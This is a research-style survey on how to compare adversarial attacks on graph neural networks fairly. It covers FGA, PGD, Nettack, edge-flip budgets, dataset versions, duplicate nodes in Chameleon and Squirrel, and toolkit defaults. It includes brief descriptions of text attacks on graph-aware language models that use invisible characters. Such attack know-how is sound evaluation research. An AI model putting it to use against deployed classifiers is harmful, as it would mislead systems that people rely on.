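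To compare only the search methods, an experimenter should train one linear surrogate and give every attack the same saved weights. Gradient attacks also work on a linear model, so in principle this puts none of them at a disadvantage. A second run, with an ordinary GCN for the gradient attacks, would show how they perform in their usual form. The attacks should also use the same labels. If one attack uses a target's true class and another uses its predicted class, their objectives will differ whenever the prediction is wrong.

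Attacks that use the same surrogate may still be tuned unequally. Peng and Xu gave each attack the best settings reported in its own paper, which is convenient and avoids deliberately weakening a competing attack. But those settings may come from a different dataset, budget or implementation of the loss, and PGD's step size is particularly sensitive to the scale of the loss. It would be fairer to give every attack the same number of tuning trials on validation nodes, especially when the new attack has been tuned on the datasets in the table.

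### Matching the permitted flips

All the attacks should choose from the same flips. For a direct attack on edges, these are all the node pairs that include the target. *Quantifying the Noise of Structural Perturbations on Graph Adversarial Attacks* removes Nettack's feature flips because its other attacks change only edges. This makes Nettack somewhat weaker than its published version, but the comparison is easier to interpret. Alternatively, every attack could change features, but then someone must decide how much of the budget a feature flip uses. Ngo and colleagues' budget formula counts a feature flip and an edge flip as one unit each, although an edge flip usually does more damage.

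A restriction can also weaken an attack so much that its name becomes misleading. Mohammadi and colleagues compared Nettack with methods that explain a prediction by finding edges whose removal would change it. To match those methods, they allowed Nettack only to delete edges. That suits their question, but the result is not comparable with ordinary Nettack. In the five-node graph from earlier sections, deleting both of t's edges lowers its margin only from 1.125 to 1, because t still has its own class-A features. No set of deletions at t causes the model to misclassify it, whereas ordinary Nettack succeeds with four flips. A table should label the restricted version "Nettack, deletions only".

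The comparison should apply the same rules to every attack but leave each attack's method unchanged. GOttack's shortlist is part of its method, so forcing it to score every pair would make it close to Nettack. A ban on leaving nodes without edges is a rule, because it limits what the attacker may do, so it should apply to every attack or to none.

The comparison is unequal if only Nettack has to pass its two tests for noticeable changes, because it then chooses from a smaller set of flips than the other attacks. FGA can easily use the degree test, since it can check each flip before making it. PGD is harder to adapt because the test concerns the combined effect of all the flips, which is not determined until PGD draws a graph. The experimenter could reject draws that fail, but a strict threshold might leave few to choose from. Since Zügner and colleagues found that the tests barely hindered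 Nettack, switching them off for every attack is the simpler choice. The test for word features has no role in a comparison of edge attacks.

### Counting flips

There are two ways to count an undirected edge as one flip. Ngo and colleagues count changes only for pairs with u < v, while Peng and Xu count every changed entry of the matrix and set the limit at 2Δ. Mixing the two conventions would halve or double an attack's budget.

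It is easy to count each flip twice when implementing L1D-RND, whose printed loop continues while |A − A′| is less than Δ. If a program counts every entry of the matrix, each flip adds two to the total, and an attack with a budget of five stops after three flips. With a budget of one it still makes one flip, so a test at the smallest budget would not reveal the mistake. Counting the changed node pairs in the finished graph is a better check than relying on each attack's own counter.

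The experimenter also has to decide whether an attack may stop early. Once the surrogate misclassifies the target, the attack could stop or use its remaining flips to lower the margin further. The extra flips may matter when the victim differs from the surrogate, because a target just past the surrogate's decision boundary may still be on the correct side of the victim's. Either rule can be fair, but only if it applies to every attack.

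### Four ways to set the budget

A simple vote shows how generous a budget is. Suppose a target has d neighbours, all of its own class, and the target and each neighbour have one vote. The true class starts with d + 1 votes. Deleting an edge removes one of them, and adding an edge to a node of another class adds a vote for the wrong side. Each flip shifts the balance by one vote, so d + 2 flips always give the wrong side a majority.

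This is Nettack's published budget. The rule is only a rough guide, because a GCN weights its votes unequally and also draws on nodes two steps away. It fits the five-node graph, where t has two neighbours and Nettack's greedy search succeeds on the fourth flip. The table compares four budget rules for a node of degree 2, where four flips win the vote, and one of degree 100, where 102 are needed. The last row uses the version of Cora with 5,069 edges.

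| Rule | Flips at degree 2 | Flips at degree 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number, here five | 5 | 5 |
| Degree plus two | 4 | 102 |
| 25 per cent of degree | 0 or 1, depending on rounding | 25 |
| 5 per cent of all edges | 253 | 253 |

A fixed budget is easy to understand and suits an attacker who can make only a few changes, whoever the target is. However, five flips are more than enough to win the vote at degree 2 and less than a twentieth of the number needed at degree 100, so an average under this rule depends heavily on the mix of target degrees. Ngo and colleagues used budgets of one to five for targets of widely varying degree. *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* used the same budgets only on targets with more than ten neighbours, where winning the vote takes at least 13 flips, so its Nettack results come from a much harder test than the original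 Nettack experiment.

A budget of the target's degree plus two edge flips adjusts for degree, but it is so large that most reasonable attacks succeed and the differences between them shrink. It also allows 102 flips at a node with 100 neighbours, which may be unrealistic. A budget of less than 100 per cent of the degree still adjusts for degree and makes the test harder. However, it can give fractions of a flip at low degrees, since 25 per cent of two neighbours is half a flip. Rounding up gives every target at least one flip, but one flip is a much larger share of a small neighbourhood than of a large one.

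A budget set as a percentage of all edges makes sense only for global attacks. On Cora, a 5 per cent budget would let an attacker add 253 neighbours to a single target that had two. Even for global attacks, the severity of a given percentage varies between graphs. Five per cent of the edges is about one flip for every 11 nodes on Cora, but about two flips per node on Squirrel, a much denser network of Wikipedia pages with 5,201 nodes and 217,073 edges. The diffusion paper goes up to 30 per cent of the edges, or about 1,520 flips on Cora, which is well past the 10 per cent at which Jo and colleagues' statistical tests began to detect attacks.

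Results for targeted attacks are most informative when reported at each budget from one to five, separately for low-degree and high-degree targets, with a budget of degree plus two added for comparison with older work. Global attacks need results at several percentage budgets, with the number of flips stated beside each. Papers count Cora's edges differently. *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* gives 5,429, which would raise the 5 per cent budget from 253 flips to 271.

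### Reusing evasion flips for poisoning

Like many others, Ngo and colleagues score the same flips before and after retraining, and they keep the victim model's hyperparameters unchanged. Their printed algorithm assigns a 1 to each correct prediction, so following it literally gives the accuracy instead of the misclassification rate.

The score after retraining shows whether flips chosen for one set of weights still work once the model has been retrained with them. It does not show how much damage a poisoning attack could do, because none of the attacks accounted for how retraining would change the weights. They used only the part of Metattack's gradient formula that holds the weights fixed.

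Retraining probably has little effect on an attack against a single target. A few edges at an unlabelled node affect training only if they change the model's input at nearby labelled nodes, so most of what the model learns stays the same. A global attack can alter the neighbourhoods of many labelled nodes at once, and its flips may lose their effect when the model is retrained. Peng and Xu's results fit this explanation. A GCN trained on Cora after PGD with cross-entropy was 83.7 per cent accurate, slightly above its 82.8 per cent on the clean graph. Meta-Self, which takes retraining into account, lowered accuracy to 75.2 per cent. A global poisoning comparison that included only PGD would make the victim look far more robust than it is.

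Retraining also adds noise. Training usually starts from random weights, so the predicted class of a node close to the decision boundary can change even if the graph doesn't. Ngo and colleagues selected targets that the original model classified correctly, including the ten with the lowest margins. A new model trained on the same clean graph might misclassify some of these, and those errors would count towards the poisoning score even though the attack didn't cause them. To measure this effect, the experimenter can retrain on the clean graph with the same random seeds and report the misclassification rate for the same targets. Without that figure, a small rise from the evasion score to the poisoning score is hard to interpret.

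### Settings to report

The middle column lists what a reader needs to repeat the comparison. The right-hand column gives a suggested starting point for comparing FGA, PGD and Nettack on single targets.

| Setting | What to state | Suggested choice |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Targeted or global, and how any attack was converted | Targeted, with PGD limited to the target's edges and loss |
| Timing | Evasion, poisoning, or evasion flips reused after retraining | Both scores, plus retraining on the clean graph |
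| Access | What each attack knows about the victim | No access to weights or outputs |
| Surrogate | Model, training settings and random seed | One saved linear model for all attacks, then a second run with a GCN |
| Labels | True or predicted classes for the targets | Predicted classes for all attacks |
| Permitted flips | Edges or features, additions or deletions, direct or indirect | Adding and deleting the target's own edges |
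| Noticeability | Tests, thresholds and any ban on isolating nodes | None for any attack |
| Budget | Rule, rounding and actual number of flips | One to five, plus degree plus two |
| Counting | How undirected edges count, and whether attacks may stop early | One flip per edge, with the full budget available to all |
| Version | FGA's gradient updates, PGD's loss, steps and draws, and any changes to Nettack | A new gradient after each FGA flip, and a tuned loss for PGD |
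| Tuning | Number of trials and the data used | The same number for every attack, on validation nodes |
| Controls | How random edges are chosen, and L1D-RND's sampling ratio | Plain random changes and L1D-RND, both at the target |

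## Choosing and preparing the datasets

The choice of graph affects how hard the attacks are. A budget of five edge flips is more than the average number of neighbours for a paper in Cora, but only about a sixth of the average number of edges for a product in Amazon Photo, a shopping network. The version of a dataset can also affect the difficulty, because files with the same name can contain different nodes, edges and features.

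The table lists ten graphs that are common in attack papers. The counts for Cora, Citeseer, Pubmed and the two Amazon graphs come from *Pitfalls of Graph Neural Network Evaluation* (Shchur, Mumme and colleagues, 2018). They cover only the largest connected component, which is the largest set of nodes that can all reach each other along edges. The counts for Cora-ML and Polblogs, from Zügner and colleagues, also cover only this component. The counts for Chameleon and Squirrel, from *Is Heterophily A Real Nightmare For Graph Neural Networks* (2021), and those for ogbn-arxiv, from Ngo and colleagues, cover the whole graph.

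| Graph | Nodes | Edges | Mean degree | Features | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2,485 | 5,069 | 4.1 | Binary words | 7 |
| Citeseer | 2,110 | 3,668 | 3.5 | Binary words | 6 |
| Pubmed | 19,717 | 44,324 | 4.5 | Weighted words | 3 |
| Cora-ML | 2,810 | 7,981 | 5.7 | Binary or continuous, by version | 7 |
| Polblogs | 1,222 | 16,714 | 27.4 | None | 2 |
| Amazon Photo | 7,487 | 119,043 | 31.8 | Words from reviews | 8 |
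| Amazon Computers | 13,381 | 245,778 | 36.7 | Words from reviews | 10 |
| Chameleon | 2,277 | 36,101 | 31.7 | Binary words | 5 |
| Squirrel | 5,201 | 217,073 | 83.5 | Binary words | 5 |
| ogbn-arxiv | 169,343 | 1,166,243 | 13.8 | Continuous embedding | 40 |

The mean degree is twice the number of edges divided by the number of nodes. It may be slightly too high for the last three graphs because their original edges are directed, so two nodes that link to each other can count as two edges.

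### What each graph tests

Most edges in the citation graphs join nodes of the same class (81 per cent in Cora, 74 per cent in Citeseer and 80 per cent in Pubmed), a property called homophily. The graphs differ in how much these edges help a classifier. Shchur and colleagues trained a GCN and two simpler models that ignore the edges, using 20 labelled nodes per class. The table compares the GCN's accuracy with that of the better of the two simpler models.

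| Graph | GCN | Best model without edges | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 81.5% | 58.2% | 23.3 |
| Citeseer | 71.9% | 61.0% | 10.9 |
| Pubmed | 77.8% | 70.0% | 7.8 |
| Amazon Photo | 91.2% | 73.0% | 18.2 |
| Amazon Computers | 82.6% | 64.1% | 18.5 |

These differences show that the words in a Pubmed paper are almost enough to classify it, while a model benefits more from relying on neighbours in Cora and the Amazon graphs. The differences don't limit the damage a structure attack can do, because misleading edges can be worse than no edges.

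Polblogs has no node features, so it is suitable only for testing attacks on structure. Experimenters usually give each blog a single feature of its own. Jin and colleagues could not use this graph to test a defence that compares the features of neighbouring nodes. They found that Metattack, with a budget of 5 per cent of the edges, lowered a GCN's accuracy on Polblogs from 95.8 to 73.9 per cent. That budget is about 836 edge flips among 1,222 blogs, or 0.7 per blog, compared with 0.1 per paper on Cora.

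Chameleon and Squirrel, two networks of Wikipedia pages, are the usual heterophilic graphs. Only 28 per cent of the edges in Chameleon and 24 per cent in Squirrel join nodes of the same class. With five classes of similar size, about 20 per cent of random edges would do so, which means a new edge to another class looks much like the edges a node already has. The last graph, ogbn-arxiv, is mainly used to test whether an attack can run at all on a larger network.

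### One name, several graphs

"Cora" can mean the whole graph of 2,708 papers or its largest connected component of 2,485. Cora-ML is a different selection of papers. Shchur and colleagues also use Cora-Full, which has 18,703 papers in 67 classes. Nettack's original results are for Cora-ML, so a new result on Cora does not reproduce or contradict them.

Citeseer varies even more. *A Targeted Universal Attack on Graph Convolutional Network* (2020) uses another version, which brings the number of published pairs of counts to at least five.

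| Source | Nodes | Edges | Mean degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Is Heterophily A Real Nightmare For Graph Neural Networks* | 3,327 | 4,732 | 2.8 |
| *A Targeted Universal Attack on Graph Convolutional Network* | 3,312 | 4,732 | 2.9 |
| Shchur and colleagues | 2,110 | 3,668 | 3.5 |
| Zügner and colleagues | 2,110 | 3,757 | 3.6 |
| Ngo and colleagues | 3,327 | 3,668 | 2.2 |

The versions with 3,327 and 3,312 nodes have the same number of edges, so the 15 extra papers probably have no edges. Shchur et al. and Zügner et al. report the same component size, but their edge counts differ by 89, possibly because one program merged mutual citations or dropped self-citations and the other did not.

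Ngo and colleagues almost certainly mixed counts from two versions of the graph. Their node count is for the whole graph, but their edge count matches the one Shchur and colleagues give for the largest component. Their Cora figures show the same mismatch, with 2,708 nodes but 5,069 edges. The error wouldn't be visible in Pubmed because its largest component contains every node.

The mixture distorts any figure calculated from both counts. It gives Cora a mean degree of 3.7, the value used earlier to estimate Nettack's budgets, but the component's mean degree is 4.1. At 4.1, attacking 1,000 targets with a budget of degree plus two would take about 6,100 flips instead of 5,700. The counts also don't show which graph Ngo and colleagues attacked. That depends on the program that loaded it, because some loaders keep only the largest component.

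Published edge counts for the same dataset can also differ by a factor of two. In their 2024 study of robustness, Wu and colleagues list 238,162 edges for Amazon Photo. That is exactly twice the 119,081 in *Characterizing the Influence of Graph Elements* (2022), so they probably counted each edge once in each direction. A budget of 5 per cent would be 11,908 flips by the higher count and 5,954 by the lower.

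The number of features also varies between versions. Ngo and colleagues list 3,132 for Chameleon and 3,148 for Squirrel, while *Is Heterophily A Real Nightmare For Graph Neural Networks* lists 2,325 and 2,089. An experimenter should therefore print the counts after loading and preparing each graph, and publish those rather than figures copied from an earlier paper.

### What preparation changes

Keeping only the largest component removes 8 per cent of Cora's papers, 37 per cent of Citeseer's and none of Pubmed's. Many of the removed papers are easy targets because they belong to small groups or have no edges.

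In the five-node graph, node t would be easier to misclassify if it had no neighbours. Its margin would be 1, all from its own features, and adding the edge t–x would lower it to −0.090, so a single flip would be enough. With its two class-A neighbours, the same flip lowers the margin only from 1.125 to 0.640. The full Citeseer graph also has more low-degree nodes that the attacker can connect to a target, and a GCN gives such neighbours more weight. The same attack can therefore score higher on the full graph than on its largest component, especially if the experimenter deliberately includes low-degree targets.

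Keeping only the largest connected component removes far less from the Amazon graphs. *Characterizing the Influence of Graph Elements* lists 7,650 nodes for Photo before this step, so the step removes 163 products, along with only 38 edges. Those edges can touch at most 76 products, so at least 87 of the 163 had no edges.

Removing edge direction is usually necessary because the standard GCN assumes a symmetric adjacency matrix. It also gives the attacker more power than an author would have. Authors can add references to their own papers but cannot easily make other papers cite them, whereas in an undirected graph, adding a reference and gaining a citation are the same edge flip. Removing direction should come before selecting the connected component, since a path that runs against a citation then counts as a connection.

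Features need the most care. Ngo and colleagues describe all three citation graphs as having binary features, but Mafi and colleagues treat Pubmed's features as continuous, and Wu and colleagues list them as TF-IDF weights. A TF-IDF weight rises the more often a word occurs in a paper and falls the more papers contain that word. It is usually a fraction, so an attack can't simply flip it between 0 and 1 as it can a binary feature.

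Nettack's formula for a feature flip replaces x with 1 − x. A word with a weight of 0.05 would therefore be raised to 0.95, making it far more prominent instead of deleting it. Ngo and colleagues' budget formula adds up absolute changes, so this would count as 0.9 of a flip. Unless they converted the features first, any feature attack they ran on Pubmed is not comparable with one on Cora.

One remedy is to replace every non-zero feature weight with 1. This discards information, so the experimenter has to retrain the victim model on the binary features and report its new clean accuracy. Another remedy is to keep the weights and attack only edges, which is enough for most comparisons of FGA, PGD and Nettack.

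Mafi and colleagues propose a third option for continuous features: limiting the sum of the squared changes. For binary features, each flip adds exactly 1 to this sum, so the limit caps the number of flips. For continuous features, the attacker can spread the same total over thousands of tiny changes. They proved that, on a linear GCN, the attack that shifts the class scores most under this limit changes every node in the graph. It moves all nodes in the same feature direction, each by an amount proportional to the square root of its degree plus one. Switching on three words in one paper is a very different attack, even with the same nominal budget.

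Some work treats Cora-ML as a graph with continuous features, whereas Zügner and colleagues assume binary ones, so the dataset's name alone doesn't determine which perturbation budget applies. Many programs also divide each node's features by their sum before training. A paper with 20 words then has nonzero entries of 0.05, and an attack that sets an entry to 1 after this step adds the equivalent of 20 words. Feature flips should therefore come before the division.

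### What the Amazon graphs add

Shchur and colleagues introduced Amazon Photo and Amazon Computers as benchmarks for node classification. Each node is a product, and an edge joins two products that customers often buy together. The features record words in product reviews, and the classes are product categories.

These graphs are homophilic, like the citation graphs, but much denser. One flip equals about a quarter of the edges of an average paper in Cora, but only 3 per cent of those of an average product in Photo. Under the simple vote described earlier, an attack needs 34 flips to change the prediction for a target with 32 neighbours of its own class, so a budget of five is far too small. A comparison on Photo can therefore show whether an attack finds unusually harmful edges or only works by adding more edges than the target originally had.

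Ngo and colleagues omit both Amazon graphs from their benchmark. Their three homophilic citation graphs average about four neighbours per node, while their two heterophilic graphs average more than 30. If an attack does better on one group than on the other, the cause could be homophily or density. Including the Amazon graphs could separate the two explanations because they are both homophilic and dense.

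Published attack results on the two Amazon graphs, Computers and Photo, are scattered. On Computers, as described earlier, EvA did more damage than PR-BCD. Wu and colleagues ran Metattack against eight models on Photo and three other graphs, and the most robust model varied by graph. With a budget of 5 per cent, AirGNN was the most accurate on Cora and Citeseer, a linear GCN on Pubmed and APPNP on Photo. AirGNN and APPNP both spread information over more than two steps, which Wu and colleagues suggest helps them capture the overall structure of Photo. *Talos* (2024), a defence paper, also tests global attacks on both Amazon graphs.

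Some researchers shrink these graphs to reduce computation. *Adversarial Graph Contrastive Learning with Information Regularization* (2022) randomly samples 5,000 nodes from any larger graph before running Metattack. If every node is equally likely to be selected, the fraction of neighbours a sampled node keeps is, on average, the fraction of the graph's nodes in the sample. For Computers that fraction is 36 per cent, so the mean degree falls from about 36 to 13. Photo's falls from 31 to 20. Sampling makes Metattack feasible, but it removes much of the density that made these graphs worth adding. Running a less computationally demanding attack on the full graph would better test the effect of density.

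### Duplicate nodes in Chameleon and Squirrel

Platonov, Diskin and colleagues (2023) described a serious error in the usual versions of Chameleon and Squirrel in *A critical look at the evaluation of GNNs under heterophily*. Each node is a Wikipedia article, classified into one of five levels of monthly traffic. Platonov and colleagues found many groups of articles with exactly the same traffic and the same neighbours. One group in Squirrel has 48 nodes, each with an average of 370,193 visits a month and the same 15 neighbours. Traffic ranges up to about 850,000, so coincidence can't explain so many matches.

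These duplicates make up 2,978 of Squirrel's 5,201 nodes and 1,387 of Chameleon's 2,277. Some duplicates of the same node end up in the training set and others in the test set, so a model can classify a test node by matching its list of neighbours to one from training. GraphSAGE, a GNN that processes a node's own features separately from its neighbours', was 74.9 per cent accurate on Chameleon's duplicates and 46.2 per cent on the other nodes.

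Platonov and colleagues removed the duplicates and retrained the models. FSGNN, a model designed for heterophilic graphs, had performed best on both original graphs. ResNet, in the table below, does not use the graph's edges.

| Model | Squirrel, original | Squirrel, filtered | Chameleon, original | Chameleon, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FSGNN | 68.9% | 35.9% | 77.9% | 40.6% |
| GCN | 39.1% | 39.5% | 50.2% | 40.9% |
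| ResNet | 33.9% | 36.6% | not compared here | 36.7% |

The leak gives an attack a second way to succeed. If the victim classifies a target by matching its exact neighbours, one flip can break the match without pushing the target towards a wrong class. Ngo and colleagues found that one flip per target did more damage on average on their heterophilic graphs than on their homophilic ones. Their node counts match those of the unfiltered graphs, so duplicates may account for part of the difference. This explanation is more plausible for Chameleon, where the GCN lost nine points after filtering, than for Squirrel, where it lost none.

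Many researchers still use the original graphs. *Efficient Dynamic Algorithms for Graph Neural Networks with Non-Linear Propagation* (2026) keeps them in its main results, calling their splits standard, and reports filtered results separately. This is a reasonable way to preserve continuity if the conclusions rest on the filtered results. Budgets also need recalculating after filtering. *The Heterophilic Graph Learning Handbook* (2024) lists 46,998 edges for filtered Squirrel, so a 5 per cent budget falls from 10,854 flips to 2,350.

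Even after filtering, Squirrel and Chameleon are not good tests of structure attacks. The GCN beats ResNet by only three points on filtered Squirrel and four on filtered Chameleon, so the edges do little to help it. Platonov and colleagues also published new heterophilic graphs, which they selected partly by checking that GNNs clearly outperform a model without edges. Those graphs are better for studying how attacks behave under heterophily.

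### Are small citation graphs enough?

The main reason to use Cora and Citeseer is that most of the attacks discussed so far have published results on one or both, so an experimenter can check a new implementation against older figures. They also need little computation. Ngo and colleagues trained models more than 453,000 times for their benchmark, which would have been impossible on large graphs. On ogbn-arxiv they used a single split, and only three of their seven attacks and two of their four undefended models finished within the time limit. A small graph allows more splits, random seeds and tuning, as well as an exhaustive search over single flips that shows how close each attack comes to the best possible result.

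The argument against citation graphs is that they resemble few networks that anyone would want to attack. Few people would gain by changing a paper's predicted topic. Ngo and colleagues point out that real networks often have much higher mean degrees, and that testing on sparse graphs hid how well high-degree nodes resist attack. They consider even ogbn-arxiv small by industry standards. Linked papers in a citation graph also tend to share a label (homophily), but a payment network may have the opposite pattern because, as Platonov and colleagues note, fraudsters often transact with honest customers.

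Cora and Citeseer can show that one attack chooses better flips than another on sparse, homophilic graphs, but they are weak evidence about how easily a criminal could fool a bank's model. A sensible set for comparing FGA, PGD and Nettack would be the largest components of Cora and Citeseer, Pubmed with edge flips only, and Amazon Photo. Attacks that scale can also run on ogbn-arxiv, and a claim about heterophily needs at least one heterophilic graph without duplicate nodes.

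### When the feature is text

In a text-attributed graph, each node comes with its original text, such as an abstract or a product description. A language model either turns the text into a list of numbers for a GNN or classifies the node directly from the text. The attacker changes words and has no direct access to the numbers.

In *Robustness in Text-Attributed Graph Learning*, Lei, Yi and colleagues (2025) tested attacks on ten text-attributed graphs, covering citations, web links, social networks and shopping. On Pubmed, the models relied mostly on text and were less vulnerable to structure attacks, which fits the small gain from edges that Shchur and colleagues found. The models depended more on structure on two shopping graphs, Photo and Computer. Despite their names, these two graphs come from a different collection than Shchur and colleagues' Amazon graphs.

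Text attacks take several forms. *Can LLMs Fool Graph Learning?* (2026) adds an edge from the target to a node of another class, then uses a language model to insert a keyword from that class into the target's text while keeping some of the original words. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graph-aware Large Language Models (LLMs)* makes changes that a human reader cannot see, either swapping letters for lookalikes or inserting invisible characters that change the order in which the text is displayed. *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* describes changes at three levels, from typos to synonyms to paraphrased sentences.

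These attacks do not measure their budgets in a common unit. Lei and colleagues count the nodes whose text the attacker changes, regardless of how much of the text is rewritten. *Can LLMs Fool Graph Learning?* limits the changes within each text, and *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graph-aware Large Language Models (LLMs)* sets the limit at 10 per cent of the average text length. None of these units converts naturally into edge flips.

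That may partly explain why the findings conflict. With the 10 per cent limit, invisible reordering did much more damage than Metattack to two language models that use graphs. By contrast, *GRAPHTEXTACK* (2025) finds that changing only text or only structure does modest damage, and argues for injecting new nodes that combine both. Lei and colleagues replaced the entire text of 40 per cent of the test nodes, and ordinary GCNs remained comparatively robust. The damage also depends on the type of model attacked. When Lei and colleagues replaced the text of 80 per cent of the training nodes on Citeseer, most GNNs lost 5 to 10 per cent in accuracy, while a language model fine-tuned on neighbours' text lost 25 per cent.

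*S-GAP* (2026) assumes an attacker who cannot query the victim and considers two settings. In the first, the attacker injects new nodes with their own text and edges. In the second, the attacker may change only the target's text and edges, which is close to Nettack's direct attack, with rewritten text in place of flipped words. The edge versions of FGA, PGD and Nettack can also be used on graphs with text, as Lei and colleagues showed for PGD. They chose the edge flips using a GCN with simple word features, then tested the altered graph on models with stronger text encoders. Feature flips cannot be used in the same way, because a gradient can indicate how a node's feature values should change, but there may be no readable text that produces those values.

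## Toolkits, default settings and computing cost

Most experimenters run attacks from a shared package instead of writing them from scratch. Each package has default values for settings the experimenter does not choose, and these defaults differ between packages for the same attack.

### What the packages contain

The table compares five packages. DeepRobust (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2020) is a library of attacks and defences for images and graphs, with nine attacks and four defences for graphs at release. GreatX covers graphs only. The Graph Robustness Benchmark (GRB) combines code with its own datasets, rules and public rankings. PyTorch Geometric is a general GNN library that includes PR-BCD, the random-block version of PGD. GAB is the code that Ngo and colleagues published with their 2026 benchmark.

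| Package | FGA | PGD on edges | Nettack | Other attacks include |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepRobust | Yes | Global | Yes | Metattack, min-max, DICE, PR-BCD |
| GreatX | Yes | Global and targeted | Yes | Metattack, min-max, SGA, node injection |
| GRB | Yes | No | No | DICE, node injection |
| PyTorch Geometric | No | Only as PR-BCD | No | |
| GAB | Yes | Targeted | Yes | SGA, PR-BCD, GOttack, L1D-RND |

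Ngo and colleagues reused code from DeepRobust and GreatX in GAB, so GAB is not an independent check on those older packages. If GAB and DeepRobust give the same score, that may be because they share code, including any mistakes in it.

DeepRobust receives only light maintenance. The latest release in piwheels' *deeprobust* listing is version 0.2.11, from July 2024, and Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, records changes to the code up to June 2025. An automated check from August 2025 found two changes and no activity on reported problems in the previous 90 days, and scored the project 1 out of 10 for maintenance. The developers have already had to release one version, 0.2.9, because Metattack ran out of memory on newer versions of PyTorch, the framework DeepRobust is built on. The same check listed 54 known security vulnerabilities, so an isolated environment is sensible for installing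 DeepRobust.

There is less evidence that the other packages are maintained. In 2021, GRB's developers promised regular updates, and parts of GreatX's documentation still use its former name, GraphWar, but neither fact shows that the code runs on a current system. PyTorch Geometric's many users outside this field don't guarantee that anyone maintains its attack code. GAB is the newest package, but it runs on Python 3.8, which stopped receiving support in 2024. Experimenters should check when a package was last changed before relying on it, and report the exact version they used.

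### One attack, two sets of defaults

PGD shows how far two packages can differ. The table compares the global version in DeepRobust's documentation with the one in GreatX's source code.

| Setting | DeepRobust | GreatX |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | Cross-entropy | Tanh margin |
| Gradient steps | 200 | 200 |
| Step size | Not a named setting | 0.1 × budget / √step |
| Random draws | Not a named setting | 20 |
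| Nodes attacked in the example | Training nodes | Test nodes |
| Labels | Supplied by the user | Predicted by the surrogate |
| Budget | Number of flips | Number of flips or share of edges |

Geisler and colleagues found on Cora ML that changing only the loss can affect PGD's results considerably. If a paper reports only "PGD, default settings", readers can't tell which of the two losses the attack used.

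The choice of nodes may matter even more. The example in DeepRobust's documentation gives PGD the training nodes, so the attack selects flips that make the model misclassify papers in its training set. Any damage to the test nodes is a side effect. Someone who copies the example and then measures test accuracy will probably underestimate PGD. Supplying the test nodes and their predicted labels instead should fix this.

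GreatX multiplies its step size by the budget. With 253 flips, which is 5 per cent of Cora's edges, the first step has a size of 25.3 and the last 1.8. With a budget of one flip, the 200 step sizes add up to only 2.7, which can be too little for a target classified by a wide margin. At a margin of 3, for example, the tanh function has a slope of about 0.01. If one candidate edge would lower the margin by 0.5 more than another, their weights would end up only about 0.013 apart. PGD would then spread its single flip over many pairs, and the random draws would choose among them with almost equal probability. Larger steps are therefore worth trying when this version is used on single targets.

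The budget setting is also easy to misread. GreatX accepts either a whole number of flips or a fraction of the edges, and a comment in its example describes 0.05 as "0.05%", although the value means 5 per cent. Depending on how the program distinguishes whole numbers from fractions, entering 1 could allow one flip, while 1.0 could allow as many flips as the graph has edges.

### Unequal defaults within one package

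Attacks can differ in their constraints even within a single package. In GreatX, PGD cannot prevent nodes from losing all their edges, while Nettack has a filter against this. A switch that permits isolated nodes can remove this difference. The targeted PGD in GreatX also works only as a direct attack, so it cannot be compared with Nettack acting through a target's neighbours.

DeepRobust has similar differences:

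- Random changes only add edges unless the user asks for deletions or flips.
- DICE receives the true labels of all nodes, including the test nodes.
- Metattack applies Nettack's degree test by default, with the same threshold of 0.004, whereas PGD has no such setting. The documentation warns that numerical precision can affect the result of the test.
- Metattack gives its two objectives equal weight by default, but the documentation's examples set that weight to 0, which drops one of them.

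DeepRobust's examples also give the attacks different access to the victim. The Metattack example trains a linear surrogate with 16 hidden units and without dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. The PGD example trains an ordinary GCN with dropout and passes this victim directly to the attack. Copying both examples therefore gives PGD the victim's weights but Metattack only a surrogate. GAB tunes its surrogates more carefully, choosing the best of 243 combinations of settings by validation accuracy. Some of these combinations have three or four layers, but Nettack's formula is for two, so anyone who reruns GAB should check which weights Nettack receives.

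Another setting to verify is whether an attack may change features. The Nettack example in DeepRobust's *Introduction to Graph Attack with Examples* returns both an altered graph and altered features, so copying it may give Nettack feature flips that the other attacks lack. DeepRobust's global attacks, by contrast, accept a setting for feature attacks, but a user reported in GitHub's *Features Attack* thread that they could find no code for them, and the reply pointed to a separate project. Comparing the features before and after each attack shows whether it changed them.

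Data loading can differ too. GreatX's PGD example keeps only Cora's largest connected component, while DeepRobust's example names the dataset and leaves any such filtering to the loader, so the same percentage budget may allow different numbers of flips. It is safest to load and split the graph once, save it, and use that copy in every package.

### GRB and its rules

In *Graph Robustness Benchmark* (GRB), Zheng, Zou and colleagues (2021) set out separate tracks for graph modification, where the attacker changes existing edges or features, and graph injection, where the attacker adds new nodes. They consider injection more realistic because an attacker can more easily create a new account than alter someone else's.

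Both tracks use evasion attacks in the inductive setting, so the defender cannot recognise the test nodes from training. The attacker sees the whole graph and the training labels but not the victim model or its defence. Zheng and colleagues call this black-box, although it is close to what most graph papers call gray-box. The attacker may query the victim a limited number of times. In the published experiments, the gradient attacks used a GCN surrogate to choose their changes.

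The injection track limits the number of nodes an attacker can add, the number of edges for each, and the range of their features. On GRB's version of Cora, an attack on all 804 test nodes may add 60 nodes with 20 edges each. That allows up to 1,200 new edges, or 23 per cent of the number already in the graph. The attacker also chooses every feature of the new nodes.

The benchmark has five graphs, from Cora with 2,680 nodes to Aminer, a citation graph with 659,574. All have continuous features, which GRB rescales to between −1 and 1. The test nodes come in three levels of difficulty:

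1. Rank all nodes by degree, and exclude the lowest and highest 5 per cent from testing.
2. Divide the rest into three equal groups by degree.
3. Draw test nodes from each group, equal to 10 per cent of the graph, to form the easy, medium and hard sets.
4. Use the remaining nodes for training (60 per cent of the graph) and validation (10 per cent).

"Easy" means easy for the attacker. On Aminer, the easy nodes have about two neighbours on average and the hard ones about 13. A fourth set, "full", combines the other three.

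Unlike Nettack, GRB does not test whether an attack's changes are noticeable. Zheng and colleagues object that comparing an altered graph with the original makes little sense for poisoning, because a defender who had the original would train on it, and one without it could not make the comparison. They prefer to judge an attack by what a defender can detect.

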